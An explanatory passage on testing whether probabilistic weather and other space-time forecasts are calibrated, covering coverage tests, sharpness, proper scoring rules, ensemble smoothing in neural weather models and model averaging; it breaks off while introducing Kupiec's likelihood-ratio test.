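# Testing whether probabilistic forecasts over space and time are calibrated: coverage tests, proper scoring rules, and why lower point error is not enough

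## What a probabilistic forecast states, and what it means for it to be calibrated

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed, while a point forecast gives a single number. Forecasters of weather, power supply, epidemics, floods and traffic issue such distributions because many decisions depend on the uncertainty as much as on the most likely value. For example, a hospital planning its beds needs to know how bad next month could plausibly be. A forecast over space and time has one distribution for every place and date. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, writes the target as Y(s, t), the value at location s and time t, and the forecast as the distribution of that value given the observed history.

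Suppose that every afternoon for a year, a forecaster predicts the next day's noon wind speed at five stations.

### One forecast in several forms

The forecaster expects a wind speed of about 8 metres per second (m/s) at station A tomorrow. The forecast density is a normal curve centred on 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and the area under the curve between any two speeds is the probability of a wind between them. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), describes the same forecast by giving the probability of a wind at or below x. Here F(10) is 0.84, so the probability of a wind above 10 m/s is 16%.

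The inverse of that function takes a probability and returns a speed, called a quantile. The 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles of this forecast are 4.7, 6.7, 8.0, 9.3 and 11.3 m/s. A list of quantiles is compact, but it doesn't specify the distribution between the listed levels or outside their range.

An ensemble is a set of alternative forecasts, called members, which users treat as draws from the forecast distribution. Ten members for station A might be 7.2, 10.1, 8.3, 4.7, 9.3, 6.7, 11.3, 7.7, 5.9 and 8.8 m/s. Their mean is 8.0 m/s and their spread, measured by the standard deviation, is 2.0 m/s. Two of the ten exceed 10 m/s, so the ensemble probability of such a wind is 20%, compared with 16% from the curve. With ten members, probabilities come in steps of ten percentage points.

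Real forecasts take all these forms. Weather centres perturb their best estimate of the present atmosphere, run each version forward through a numerical model, and use the results as an ensemble. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares three statistical methods for predicting hourly wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The simplest, persistence, adds each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest measured wind speed, which gives a small ensemble. The autoregressive method predicts from recent values of the same series and produces a normal distribution, with the small probability below zero moved to exactly zero. The regime-switching space–time (RST) method also uses data from two weather towers elsewhere in the region and fits a separate model to each wind regime.

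### Accuracy, coverage, calibration and sharpness

The results at the five stations on one day might be as follows. Each 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of that station's forecast.

| Station | Point forecast (m/s) | 90% interval (m/s) | Outcome (m/s) | Error (m/s) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4.7–11.3 | 9 | +1 | yes |
| B | 5 | 3.4–6.6 | 7 | +2 | no |
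| C | 12 | 7.9–16.1 | 11 | −1 | yes |
| D | 6 | 3.5–8.5 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| E | 10 | 5.1–14.9 | 6 | −4 | yes |

Point accuracy is how close the single-number forecasts are to the outcomes. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, which gives (1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 1.6 m/s. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which gives √(22/5) = 2.1 m/s. Squaring gives more weight to the one large miss at station E. Neither measure uses the intervals.

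A prediction interval's nominal level, here 90%, is the probability the forecast assigns to the outcome falling inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside their intervals, here four out of five, or 80%. Station E had the largest error, but its outcome was covered because its interval was wide. Station B's outcome fell outside its interval even though its error was half as large.

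A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if events given probability p happen with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). If a forecast gives 10 m/s winds a 16% chance on each of 100 occasions, such winds should occur on about 16 of them. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) gives an equivalent definition, in which a forecast is calibrated if nobody can tell the outcome apart from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Weather forecasters often call this property reliability.

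Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. The usual measure is average interval width, which is 6.6 m/s in the table above. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can compute it before observing any outcomes.

The Stateline comparison has all of these quantities for 5,136 hourly forecasts from May to November 2003:

| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals (m/s) | MAE (m/s) |
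|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.53 |
| RST | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 1.34 |

RST had the smallest error and by far the narrowest intervals, and Gneiting and colleagues ranked it first overall. But of the three methods, its 90% intervals had coverage furthest from 90%. The autoregressive method had coverage closest to 90%, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of outcomes, so they were too wide. Coverage at one nominal level is therefore only partial evidence of calibration, which concerns every level.

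### Why cases must be pooled

Station B's outcome fell outside its 90% interval, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. Nor does Station A's outcome of 9 m/s prove its forecast right, because many other distributions also allow a wind of 9 m/s. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) describes the general problem. Ideally, each forecast distribution would equal the distribution from which that day's outcome is drawn, but there is only one draw, and no one can infer a distribution from one draw. Testers therefore have to judge a collection of forecasts together.

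The number of cases needed to check coverage depends on its standard error. If the cases are independent, the coverage of a correct 90% interval over n cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). This is 13 percentage points for five cases, 3 points for a hundred and 0.3 points for ten thousand. The 80% coverage in the five-station table is unremarkable because it is within one standard error of 90%.

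A year of daily forecasts at five stations gives 1,825 pairs of forecast and outcome. The formula would put the standard error at 0.7 points, but it assumes that the pairs are independent, and they are not. A front that arrives six hours early can cause errors at all five stations on the same day, and unusual weather can cause errors for several days in a row.

Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured the effect of correlation between cells for temperature forecasts on a global grid of 2,048 cells over 1,086 consecutive days. The 90% intervals, fitted cell by cell on earlier years, covered 89.7% of outcomes one day ahead, close to the target. However, the share of the globe covered varied from day to day far more than it would have if the cells were independent. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that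 would carry as much information as the correlated ones, was 432 cells at one day ahead and 256 at ten days. With independent cells, it would have been about 1,660 after allowing for their unequal areas.

Misses also clustered in time. In forecasts made ten days ahead, when the forecast for a cell missed on one day, it missed again the next day 44% of the time, compared with 11% after Mariya shuffled the order of the days. The forecasts came from a small neural network with little skill at that range, but both kinds of clustering also appeared in the operational forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF.

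Pooling can also hide miscalibration when places differ. In the same experiment, a single interval width for the entire globe gave 93.9% coverage five days ahead, but the intervals were too wide in the tropics and too narrow at middle and high latitudes, where coverage in large regions fell to around 70%. Marginal coverage is the average over all cases, places and times, while conditional coverage is coverage within one region, season or type of forecast. If 90% intervals have 99% coverage at a sheltered station and 81% at an exposed one, their average coverage is 90%, even though the intervals are too wide at the first station and too narrow at the second. Similarly, Hamill and Juras (2006) warned in *Measuring forecast skill* that many common scores can misreport skill when they pool places and dates with different climates.

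The conditional figure usually matters most in practice. As *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) points out, people make decisions on individual forecasts and need to know whether the stated uncertainty can guide them in the situation at hand. But splitting the data by region and season leaves fewer cases in each part, and dependence between cases already makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of cases.

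### The evidence and the aim

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts issued and their outcomes. He set out this approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and called it "prequential", a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential". In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk state precisely that a criterion may depend on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that actually occurred, but on nothing else about the forecaster's strategy.

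Dawid's principle excludes tests that depend on what a model would have forecast if the weather had been different. Two models might issue identical rain probabilities each day, but would have disagreed if Tuesday had been dry. Their chances of rain on Friday, averaged over all the weather that might have happened, can then differ. A test based on those averages could pass one model and fail the other, even though both issued the same forecasts.

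The rule makes it possible to test very different forecasters, because a physical simulation, a neural network and a person on television all produce the same kind of record. Dawid (2014) stresses in *On Individual Risk* that no one has to know the "true" probability of rain, or even believe that one exists. Gneiting and colleagues extended the idea beyond sequences in time, so that the cases can be places or subjects as well as dates.

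A forecaster can still earn a good record by issuing very wide intervals. One criterion in Dawid and Vovk requires that, when intervals are offered at odds of at least 99 to 1, at least 99% of outcomes fall inside them in the long run. A wind-speed interval from dead calm to hurricane force meets this criterion because it always contains the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the aim, now standard, of maximising the sharpness of the forecast distributions subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by narrowing it.

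### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecaster who ignores today's weather and always issues the long-run climate distribution shows most clearly why the second part is needed. Gneiting and colleagues simulated such a forecaster. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to represent the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the second distribution. The climatological forecaster always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes across all occasions (variance 1 from the changing state plus 1 from the remaining chance).

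The 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage for both forecasters, catching 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but their average widths were 3.29 and 4.65. The climatological forecaster is calibrated over the whole run, but its intervals are 41% wider and its forecast is the same every day. A theorem in the same paper shows that the extra width is unavoidable. Any forecaster who always issues the same distribution, and is calibrated in this sense, must give it a variance at least as large as the average variance of nature's own distributions. The two variances are equal only if nature's mean never changes.

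Forecasts with the same marginal coverage can differ in conditional coverage. The climatological 90% interval contains 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 but 63% when μ is 2. Dawid makes the same point with rain that falls on every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and so is one who says 100% for every rainy day and 0% for every dry day. But on odd-numbered days alone, the first forecaster still says 50% even though it always rains.

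Dawid strengthens the requirement until forecasts must be calibrated on every subset of days that one could pick out with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Two forecasters who use the same information and both meet this requirement must, in the long run, issue nearly the same probabilities, so neither can be much sharper than the other. Real records are far too short to check every such subset. We can therefore verify only a weaker form of calibration, which is why sharpness has to be a separate aim.

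If two forecasts pass a calibration test, the narrower one is not necessarily better. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that satisfy a standard calibration condition but are sharper than the distributions that generate the outcomes, in the sense that their total variance is smaller.

Testing starts with crude checks and moves to more demanding ones. The first step is to check coverage at a few nominal levels, allowing for dependence between observations. Histograms of PIT values (the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the outcome) then show calibration at all levels together. Proper scoring rules, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), combine calibration and sharpness in one number for comparing forecasters. Forecasts can do well on all of these at each station and still misjudge how often the wind drops at all five stations at once, which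 is what a power grid operator most needs to know, so joint behaviour needs separate checks. The last step is to check extremes, which have the fewest outcomes to test against.

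## Why a smaller point error does not show that the uncertainty is right

Point error depends only on the centre of a forecast, while calibration also depends on the width of the distribution around it. If a new model reduces point error but does not adjust the width to match, coverage can move further from the nominal level.

### Coverage depends on the ratio of stated width to error

Suppose that the errors at one station follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that σ is also the RMSE. Around each point forecast, the forecaster states a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A central interval extends z·s to either side of the point forecast, where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 0.674 for a 50% interval. The outcome falls inside if the error is no larger than z·s in either direction. Dividing the error by σ gives a standard normal variable, so

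coverage = 2Φ(z·s/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The error σ appears only in the ratio s/σ. If the ratio is 1, coverage is at its nominal level whether the errors are large or small.

| RMSE, σ (m/s) | Stated standard deviation, s (m/s) | s/σ | Width of 90% interval (m/s) | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 90% | 50% |
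| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 6.6 | 97% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 73% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 4.9 | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a forecaster starts with σ = s = 2 and then adopts a model that cuts the RMSE by a quarter, to 1.5 m/s. The MAE of normal errors is about 0.8σ, so it also falls by a quarter, from 1.6 to 1.2 m/s. The last three rows all have these smaller errors, but their 90% intervals cover 97%, 73% and 90% of outcomes. With s = 1, outcomes fall outside the interval 27% of the time, nearly three times as often as stated. The forecaster in the top row has twice this RMSE but correct coverage. Even the CRPS improves in both miscalibrated cases, from 1.13 to about 0.87 m/s.

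The formula assumes that σ is the same every day, which is rarely true. If σ is 1 m/s on settled days and 2.65 m/s on equally many unsettled days, the overall RMSE is 2 m/s. A forecaster who always states s = 2 m/s then has an overall ratio of 1. The 90% intervals cover 89% of outcomes overall, but 99.9% on settled days and 79% on unsettled ones. The ratio therefore has to be right in each situation, and a single average error can't show whether it is.

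Improving point accuracy can change the ratio of error to stated uncertainty if nobody refits the uncertainty, if training smooths the forecasts towards their mean, or if averaging several models lowers the error without lowering the stated uncertainty by the same proportion.

### Widths that nobody refits

A forecaster might estimate s from the errors of an old model, replace the model with a more accurate one, and keep the old s. The intervals are then too wide, as in the 97% row of the table. Intervals are too narrow when a model is used in harder conditions than those in which s was estimated. If s = 1.5 but the errors have grown to σ = 2, the 90% intervals cover only 78% of outcomes. The persistence method at Stateline is less exposed to both problems because its spread always reflects its latest errors.

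When a neural network generates the spread, its training may not reward the right width. Monte Carlo dropout makes an ensemble with little computation by switching off a random part of the network in each run, so that repeated runs differ. Several early weather models used it and produced ensembles that were too narrow. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) attributes this to training objectives such as mean squared error, which do not reward spread. Squared error on individual runs even penalises spread, as the next calculation shows.

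### Smoothing and the √2 result

Let Y be tomorrow's wind, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its distribution given everything known today. The expected squared error of a single-number forecast x is

E(Y − x)² = σ² + (x − μ)²,

which is smallest when x = μ. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean, as *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes. That mean may not be a plausible outcome. If a storm has an even chance of arriving before noon, bringing a wind of 16 m/s instead of 4 m/s, the best forecast by squared error is 10 m/s, which will occur in neither case.

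Now compare the mean with a realistic forecast X, one that behaves like a possible outcome. In a perfect ensemble, each member is a draw from the same distribution as Y and is independent of Y given today's information. The cross term vanishes, so

E(Y − X)² = E(Y − μ)² + E(X − μ)² = 2σ².

A single realistic forecast therefore has an RMSE of √2σ, or about 1.41σ, while the mean of a large perfect ensemble has an RMSE of σ. The meteorologist C. E. Leith derived this result in 1974. Three decades later, Palmer, Buizza and colleagues explained it in *Ensemble prediction* to users of the ECMWF ensemble, some of whom had wondered whether the larger errors of individual members meant that the members were simply degraded forecasts. Individual members of a perfect ensemble also have larger errors than the mean, so the larger errors did not show that the members were degraded.

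The factor also appears at very long range, where the best available mean is the climate average. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) explains that the RMSE of a model with a realistic climate should level off at √2 times the RMSE of a forecast that always gives the climate average. A model whose RMSE levels off lower has lost some of its natural variability.

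Smoothing alone can thus lower the RMSE. Suppose that a developer shrinks each member's departure from μ by a factor a. The error of a single forecast becomes σ√(1 + a²). The mean of a large ensemble stays at μ, so its error is still σ, but the spread falls to aσ. If the distributions are normal, the coverage formula gives the following:

| Factor a | RMSE of a single forecast | RMSE of the ensemble mean | Spread | Coverage of 90% interval |
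|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41σ | σ | σ | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.28σ | σ | 0.8σ | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.12σ | σ | 0.5σ | 59% |
| 0 | σ | σ | 0 | 0% |

A developer who looked only at the RMSE of single forecasts would think the model improves with each row of this table, although it has no new information about the weather and its intervals are getting worse.

Palmer and colleagues describe an ECMWF experiment that reduced the perturbations to ensemble members' starting states by 30% to 50% for 29 forecasts from April and May 2005. Individual members became more accurate on average, but the ensemble became worse at distinguishing above-normal temperatures from the rest. The members stayed too close to the unperturbed forecast, so the ensemble was overconfident when the atmosphere was hard to predict.

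Smoothing is common in neural weather models. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) found visible smoothing at small scales in Huawei's Pangu-Weather and advised comparing RMSE alongside "forecast activity", a measure of how much a forecast varies. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), all seven models trained on mean squared error had too little small-scale variation, whatever their architecture, while three models trained with probabilistic objectives did not.

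However, an ensemble can be well calibrated even when its members are too smooth. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) treats blurring and ensemble quality as separate problems. It cites a large ensemble that had overly smooth members but was well calibrated once its designers had perturbed the initial states. Spread depends on the perturbations as well as the model, so testers have to measure it.

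### The lagged-ensemble comparison of 2024

By 2023, several neural models had lower RMSE than ECMWF's physical model, but most published comparisons scored single forecasts. Comparing ensembles was difficult because each group perturbed its model differently, so a difference in score could come from the perturbations or from the model. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building every model's ensemble in the same way, from archived single forecasts.

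Their method, lagged ensembling, dates from the 1980s. An ensemble for noon on Friday consists of forecasts for that moment that started at different times. Brenowitz and colleagues used nine starting times, 12 hours apart, from two days before the nominal start to two days after it. Some members therefore use information from after the nominal start, so the method can't be used for real forecasting, but it can be used to compare models on past weather. The forecasts started between January and October 2018, a period that none of the neural models had been trained on. The team scored the ensembles two to eight days ahead against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

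Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both had a lower RMSE for single forecasts than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES. GraphCast had the lowest, and its lead grew with the forecast range. All three were virtually tied on the RMSE of the ensemble mean and on the CRPS. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather, Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many ranges. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread relative to the error of its mean than the other two.

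Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that GraphCast's training removed variation that a realistic forecast would keep. A neural weather model typically predicts six hours ahead, then uses its own output as input for the next six hours. GraphCast's developers trained it on the accumulated squared error of such chains, up to three days long. The conditional mean three days ahead is much smoother than the one six hours ahead, because more of the weather is unpredictable by then, so training on long chains should make the forecasts smoother.

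To test this, the team first trained another neural model, SFNO, on single six-hour steps. They then fine-tuned it on progressively longer chains and saved versions at 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps, the last covering almost three days. For temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the RMSE of single forecasts fell substantially as the chains grew longer, while the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less. For a given ensemble-mean error, each lengthening of the chains reduced the spread, moving it away from the roughly one-to-one relation between spread and error in the lagged ensemble of ECMWF's model. The table of shrinkage factors shows the same pattern, though the small gains in the ensemble scores suggest that the longer training also improved the forecasts in ways that shrinkage doesn't explain.

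The architecture also affects the spread relative to error. SFNO models compress the global map to a coarser grid before processing it. In a separate set of these models, versions that compressed the map less had more spread relative to their error, but their scores did not improve significantly. The spread can therefore change with little effect on a measure of overall skill.

In a lagged ensemble, members that start later are usually more accurate, so the members are not interchangeable, and even a good model's spread need not exactly equal its error. For this reason, Brenowitz and colleagues used ECMWF's model as a reference and mostly compared the models' spreads with each other. The SFNO versions differed only in their fine-tuning, so the evidence that multi-step training reduces spread is stronger than the evidence on how far any one model was from calibration.

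### What later models changed

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. GraphCast's successor, GenCast, dropped the multi-step fine-tuning and generates each member from random noise, so the members are samples of possible weather rather than approximations to its mean. Other developers included spread in the training objective. Rühling Cachay and colleagues first train their network on absolute error and then fine-tune it on the CRPS, running it twice for each case with different dropout. The loss is the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the distance between the runs. If the runs are identical, the subtracted term is zero, so making them differ can lower the loss, as long as this does not push them too far from the outcome.

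Their best version combines four networks fine-tuned in this way. Its spread is above 85% of the RMSE of the ensemble mean for nearly all variables and ranges. This is much better than earlier dropout models, but if errors are normal, a 90% interval would still cover only about 84% of outcomes at a ratio of 0.85. In one of their experiments, a different source of randomness generally brought the spread closer to the error but made the CRPS significantly worse up to a week ahead. So even with training on a proper scoring rule, the model with the best score may not be the best calibrated.

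*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach with Pangu-Weather's architecture, adding random perturbations to both the weather state and the network's parameters and refining the model with a version of the CRPS. Its forecasts generally had less spread than those of GenCast and the ECMWF ensemble. Spread was close to error for near-ground temperature at short and medium range, but still too small for some winds.

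Models that include a deterministic component can still lose spread. *VistaCast* (2026), which forecasts several weeks ahead, reports that its deterministic part contracts the ensemble. It counters this by fine-tuning small ensembles over long chains of daily steps and slightly inflating the spread when it issues forecasts. Multi-step training alone is still used where the aim is a single accurate forecast, as in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025). Some 2026 ensembles have nearly ideal average spread. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) reports a spread-to-error ratio that rises from 0.90 at one day to 1.00 at fifteen days.

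### Averaging several models

Smoothing tends to make forecasts too confident, but averaging can make them too cautious. Suppose that several models each issue a distribution, and the forecaster combines them in a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. Let D be the disagreement between the models, measured as the variance of their means. Two identities then hold:

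squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the models − D

variance of the pooled distribution = average variance of the models + D

Disagreement between models lowers the pooled forecast's error because their mistakes partly cancel out. It also widens the pooled distribution, which gives some probability to outcomes near each model's forecast. If each model's variance matched its squared error before pooling, the pooled variance is too large by 2D on average, where D is the average squared difference between the models' mean forecasts and the pooled mean.

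*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasts, where the average variance is 3.5 and the expected disagreement is two thirds. The squared error of the average forecast is 2.83, but the pool has a variance of 4.16. If we treat both as normal, a 90% interval from the pool would cover about 95% of outcomes. Averaging the models' quantiles instead leaves the variance at 3.5, which is closer to 2.83 but still too large.

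*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a linear pool of differing forecasts is overdispersed if each forecast has the right dispersion. Pooling can still help when the individual forecasts are too narrow, because the extra width brings the combined forecast closer to calibration. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that this is often the case. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that diversity among models, which is usually the reason for combining them, also inflates the spread.

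McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found the same effect in forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. They used climate model simulations, which provide far more data than the historical record. Each neural network took three months of ocean temperature, heat content and wind stress, and gave probabilities for four equally common states, from La Niña (cold) to El Niño (warm), in each of the next 24 months. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, using a different span of simulated years for each ensemble. Networks within an ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each ensemble's forecast was the average of its networks' probabilities.

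In tests on simulations held back from training, each ensemble predicted the correct state more often than any of its 100 networks, but had a higher calibration error than almost all of them. This error is the average gap between the probability given to the most likely state and how often that state occurred, with forecasts grouped by that probability. The ensembles were underconfident, mainly in the first few months. At ranges up to about three months, this made them score worse than the best single network on two proper scoring rules, even though they were right more often.

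Suppose, for example, that each network gives its most likely state a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. Averaging their probabilities cancels some of their mistakes, so the ensemble might be right 75% of the time. But the ensemble's highest probability can't exceed the average of the networks' highest probabilities, which is 70%. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, and becomes more so as its accuracy improves.

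McAfee and Barnes corrected this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A T below 1 sharpens the forecast. For example, T = 0.88 turns probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% into about 75%, 8%, 8% and 8%. They chose a separate T for each forecast range, using simulations that were not used for training or testing. The ensembles' calibration errors then fell within the range of the individual networks' errors, and the deficit in the short-range scores disappeared.

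The original miscalibration was modest, and McAfee and Barnes still describe the unscaled ensembles as well calibrated. Part of the problem at short range came from training each network on all 24 months at once, but the underconfidence remained when they trained separate networks for separate ranges. Their result differs from the usual finding in machine learning that ensembles improve calibration, because neural networks are often overconfident and these were not. Averaging can therefore help or harm calibration, depending on the models being averaged, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show which has happened.

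### What point forecasts reveal about attainable skill

There is a good argument for taking point error seriously even in probabilistic forecasting. Better point forecasts often make sharper calibrated forecasts possible. In the first table, the forecaster who cut σ to 1.5 m/s and refitted s to match had correct coverage with intervals a quarter narrower than before. Fitting a width to past errors is also usually far easier than building a better model.

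*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a measure, the potential CRPS. They wanted to compare neural and physical weather models more fairly, because developers can train a neural network directly on the squared error later used to judge it, whereas physical models have no such training target. Their method takes a set of point forecasts and outcomes, converts each forecast into a distribution, and averages the CRPS of those distributions.

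The conversion assumes that a higher point forecast should never mean a lower distribution. Among the distributions that satisfy this assumption, it finds those with the smallest average CRPS on the data. The five-station table in the previous section gives a small example. The point forecasts, in increasing order, were 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 m/s, and the corresponding outcomes were 7, 6, 9, 6 and 11 m/s. To estimate the probability of a wind at or below 8 m/s, the method assigns 1 to each case where this happened and 0 to the others, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The probability must not rise as the forecast increases, but these values rise from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth cases. The method therefore replaces those two values with their average, giving probabilities of 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%. Repeating this for every threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast. Real applications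 need hundreds of cases.

Only the order of the point forecasts affects the result, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the score unchanged. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that depended on a known weather state. They scored four sets of point forecasts containing exactly the same information:

| Point forecast | RMSE | MAE | Potential CRPS |
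|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome given the state | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome given the state | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile of the outcome given the state | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

Ordinary point errors depend partly on which summary of the distribution the forecaster issues. The RMSE of the 90% quantile is 64% higher than that of the mean, yet either could come from an equally good probabilistic forecast.

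On real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than Pangu-Weather and HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind speed. This held at every lead time tested, from one to ten days, when all three models started from the same analysis of the weather and were scored against it. The result need not contradict the near tie in the lagged ensembles, because the two studies used different variables and measured different properties of the forecasts. A lagged ensemble keeps the spread of the model's own forecasts, while the potential CRPS discards that spread and scores the best distributions that can be fitted once the outcomes are known. GraphCast's forecasts could therefore contain more information about the outcome but vary too little to make a good ensemble without correction.

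Across the globe, the potential CRPS of HRES also correlated very closely with the actual CRPS of the operational ECMWF ensemble. It was slightly lower (better) than the ensemble's CRPS one day ahead and higher at seven and ten days, when an ensemble has information about the day's uncertainty that a single forecast lacks. The close correlation is good evidence that point forecasts can indicate the skill a well-built ensemble would reach.

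Potential CRPS does not test the uncertainty that a forecaster states. It is calculated by converting point forecasts into distributions, which are fitted to the same outcomes used to score them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) specifies a separate fit for each variable, grid point and forecast range. The fitted distributions are calibrated on those data by construction, so the score can't reveal miscalibration in the original system. It also does not measure how errors at different places are related. If two forecasters issued the same point forecasts with an RMSE of 1.5 m/s, but one stated a standard deviation of 1 m/s and the other 2 m/s, their potential CRPS would be identical because the calculation does not use the stated standard deviations. Their 90% intervals, however, would cover 73% and 97% of outcomes.

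## Testing coverage when errors are correlated across places and days

A coverage test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference between coverage and the nominal level as large as the one observed. Counting the outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals is easier than choosing cases that represent how people will use the forecasts, or judging how much the count varies by chance when forecasts for neighbouring stations and consecutive days tend to miss together.

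### Setting up the test

The test should use outcomes that were not used to build the forecasts and that come from later dates than the training data. If a tester picks test days at random from the whole record, most of them will fall between training days with similar weather, and the forecasts will look better than they will in real use. Leaving a gap between the training and test periods that is longer than a typical spell of weather further reduces this similarity.

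If the model will also be used in places without measurements, the tester has to hold out places as well as dates. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, compared ways of correcting ECMWF's 50-member ensemble forecasts for Germany two days ahead. Lakatos used 69 of the 99 temperature stations for training and the other 30 only for testing. The models for each test day were trained only on data from earlier days.

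One of these models passes information between stations up to 50 km apart, so a held-out station can have training stations close by. Testing on such stations is fair for a model that fills gaps in an existing network, but a model meant for a region with no stations needs the harder test of predicting a whole region left out of the training data. Lakatos also kept only the 99 of 419 temperature stations with complete records, and coverage could differ at stations with incomplete records.

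Testers should save the full forecast distributions as issued, either as every ensemble member or as a dense set of quantiles. Someone who has saved only the 90% intervals can't later check the 50% intervals or calculate the CRPS. Testers should also choose the nominal levels and subgroups before looking at the outcomes. Five levels, four seasons and 50 stations give 1,000 coverage figures, and some of these will be far from nominal by chance alone.

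The next step is to count hits, the outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and misses, the outcomes that fall outside (papers on bank risk often use "hit" in the opposite sense). Each coverage figure should appear beside the average interval width, because a forecaster can raise coverage by widening the intervals.

### What the range of an ensemble should cover

It is tempting to expect the range from the lowest to the highest ensemble member to contain every outcome. But in a calibrated ensemble of K members, the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, so the outcome falls below all the members with probability 1/(K + 1). It falls above them all with the same probability. The range should therefore cover

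1 − 2/(K + 1) = (K − 1)/(K + 1)

of outcomes. This is 82% for 10 members, 90% for 19 and 96% for 50. The persistence method at Stateline used 19 past errors, so its range is exactly a 90% interval.

More generally, the interval from the jth lowest to the jth highest member should cover (K + 1 − 2j)/(K + 1) of outcomes. With 50 members, the interval between the third lowest and third highest should cover 88.2%. If a tester treated it as a 90% interval, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to fall short by 1.8 percentage points.

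### Three tests and their assumptions

Let α be the nominal miss rate, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and suppose that x of N outcomes miss. If every case misses with probability α, independently of the others, then x follows a binomial distribution. For large N, the tester can calculate

z = (coverage − (1 − α)) / √(α(1 − α)/N)

and reject the stated coverage at the 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96. For small N, exact binomial probabilities are better.

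The other two tests come from finance, where banks forecast a quantile of their trading losses, called value-at-risk, and supervisors count the days with larger losses. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test. It compares the probability of the observed misses at the nominal rate α with their probability at the observed rate a = x/N:

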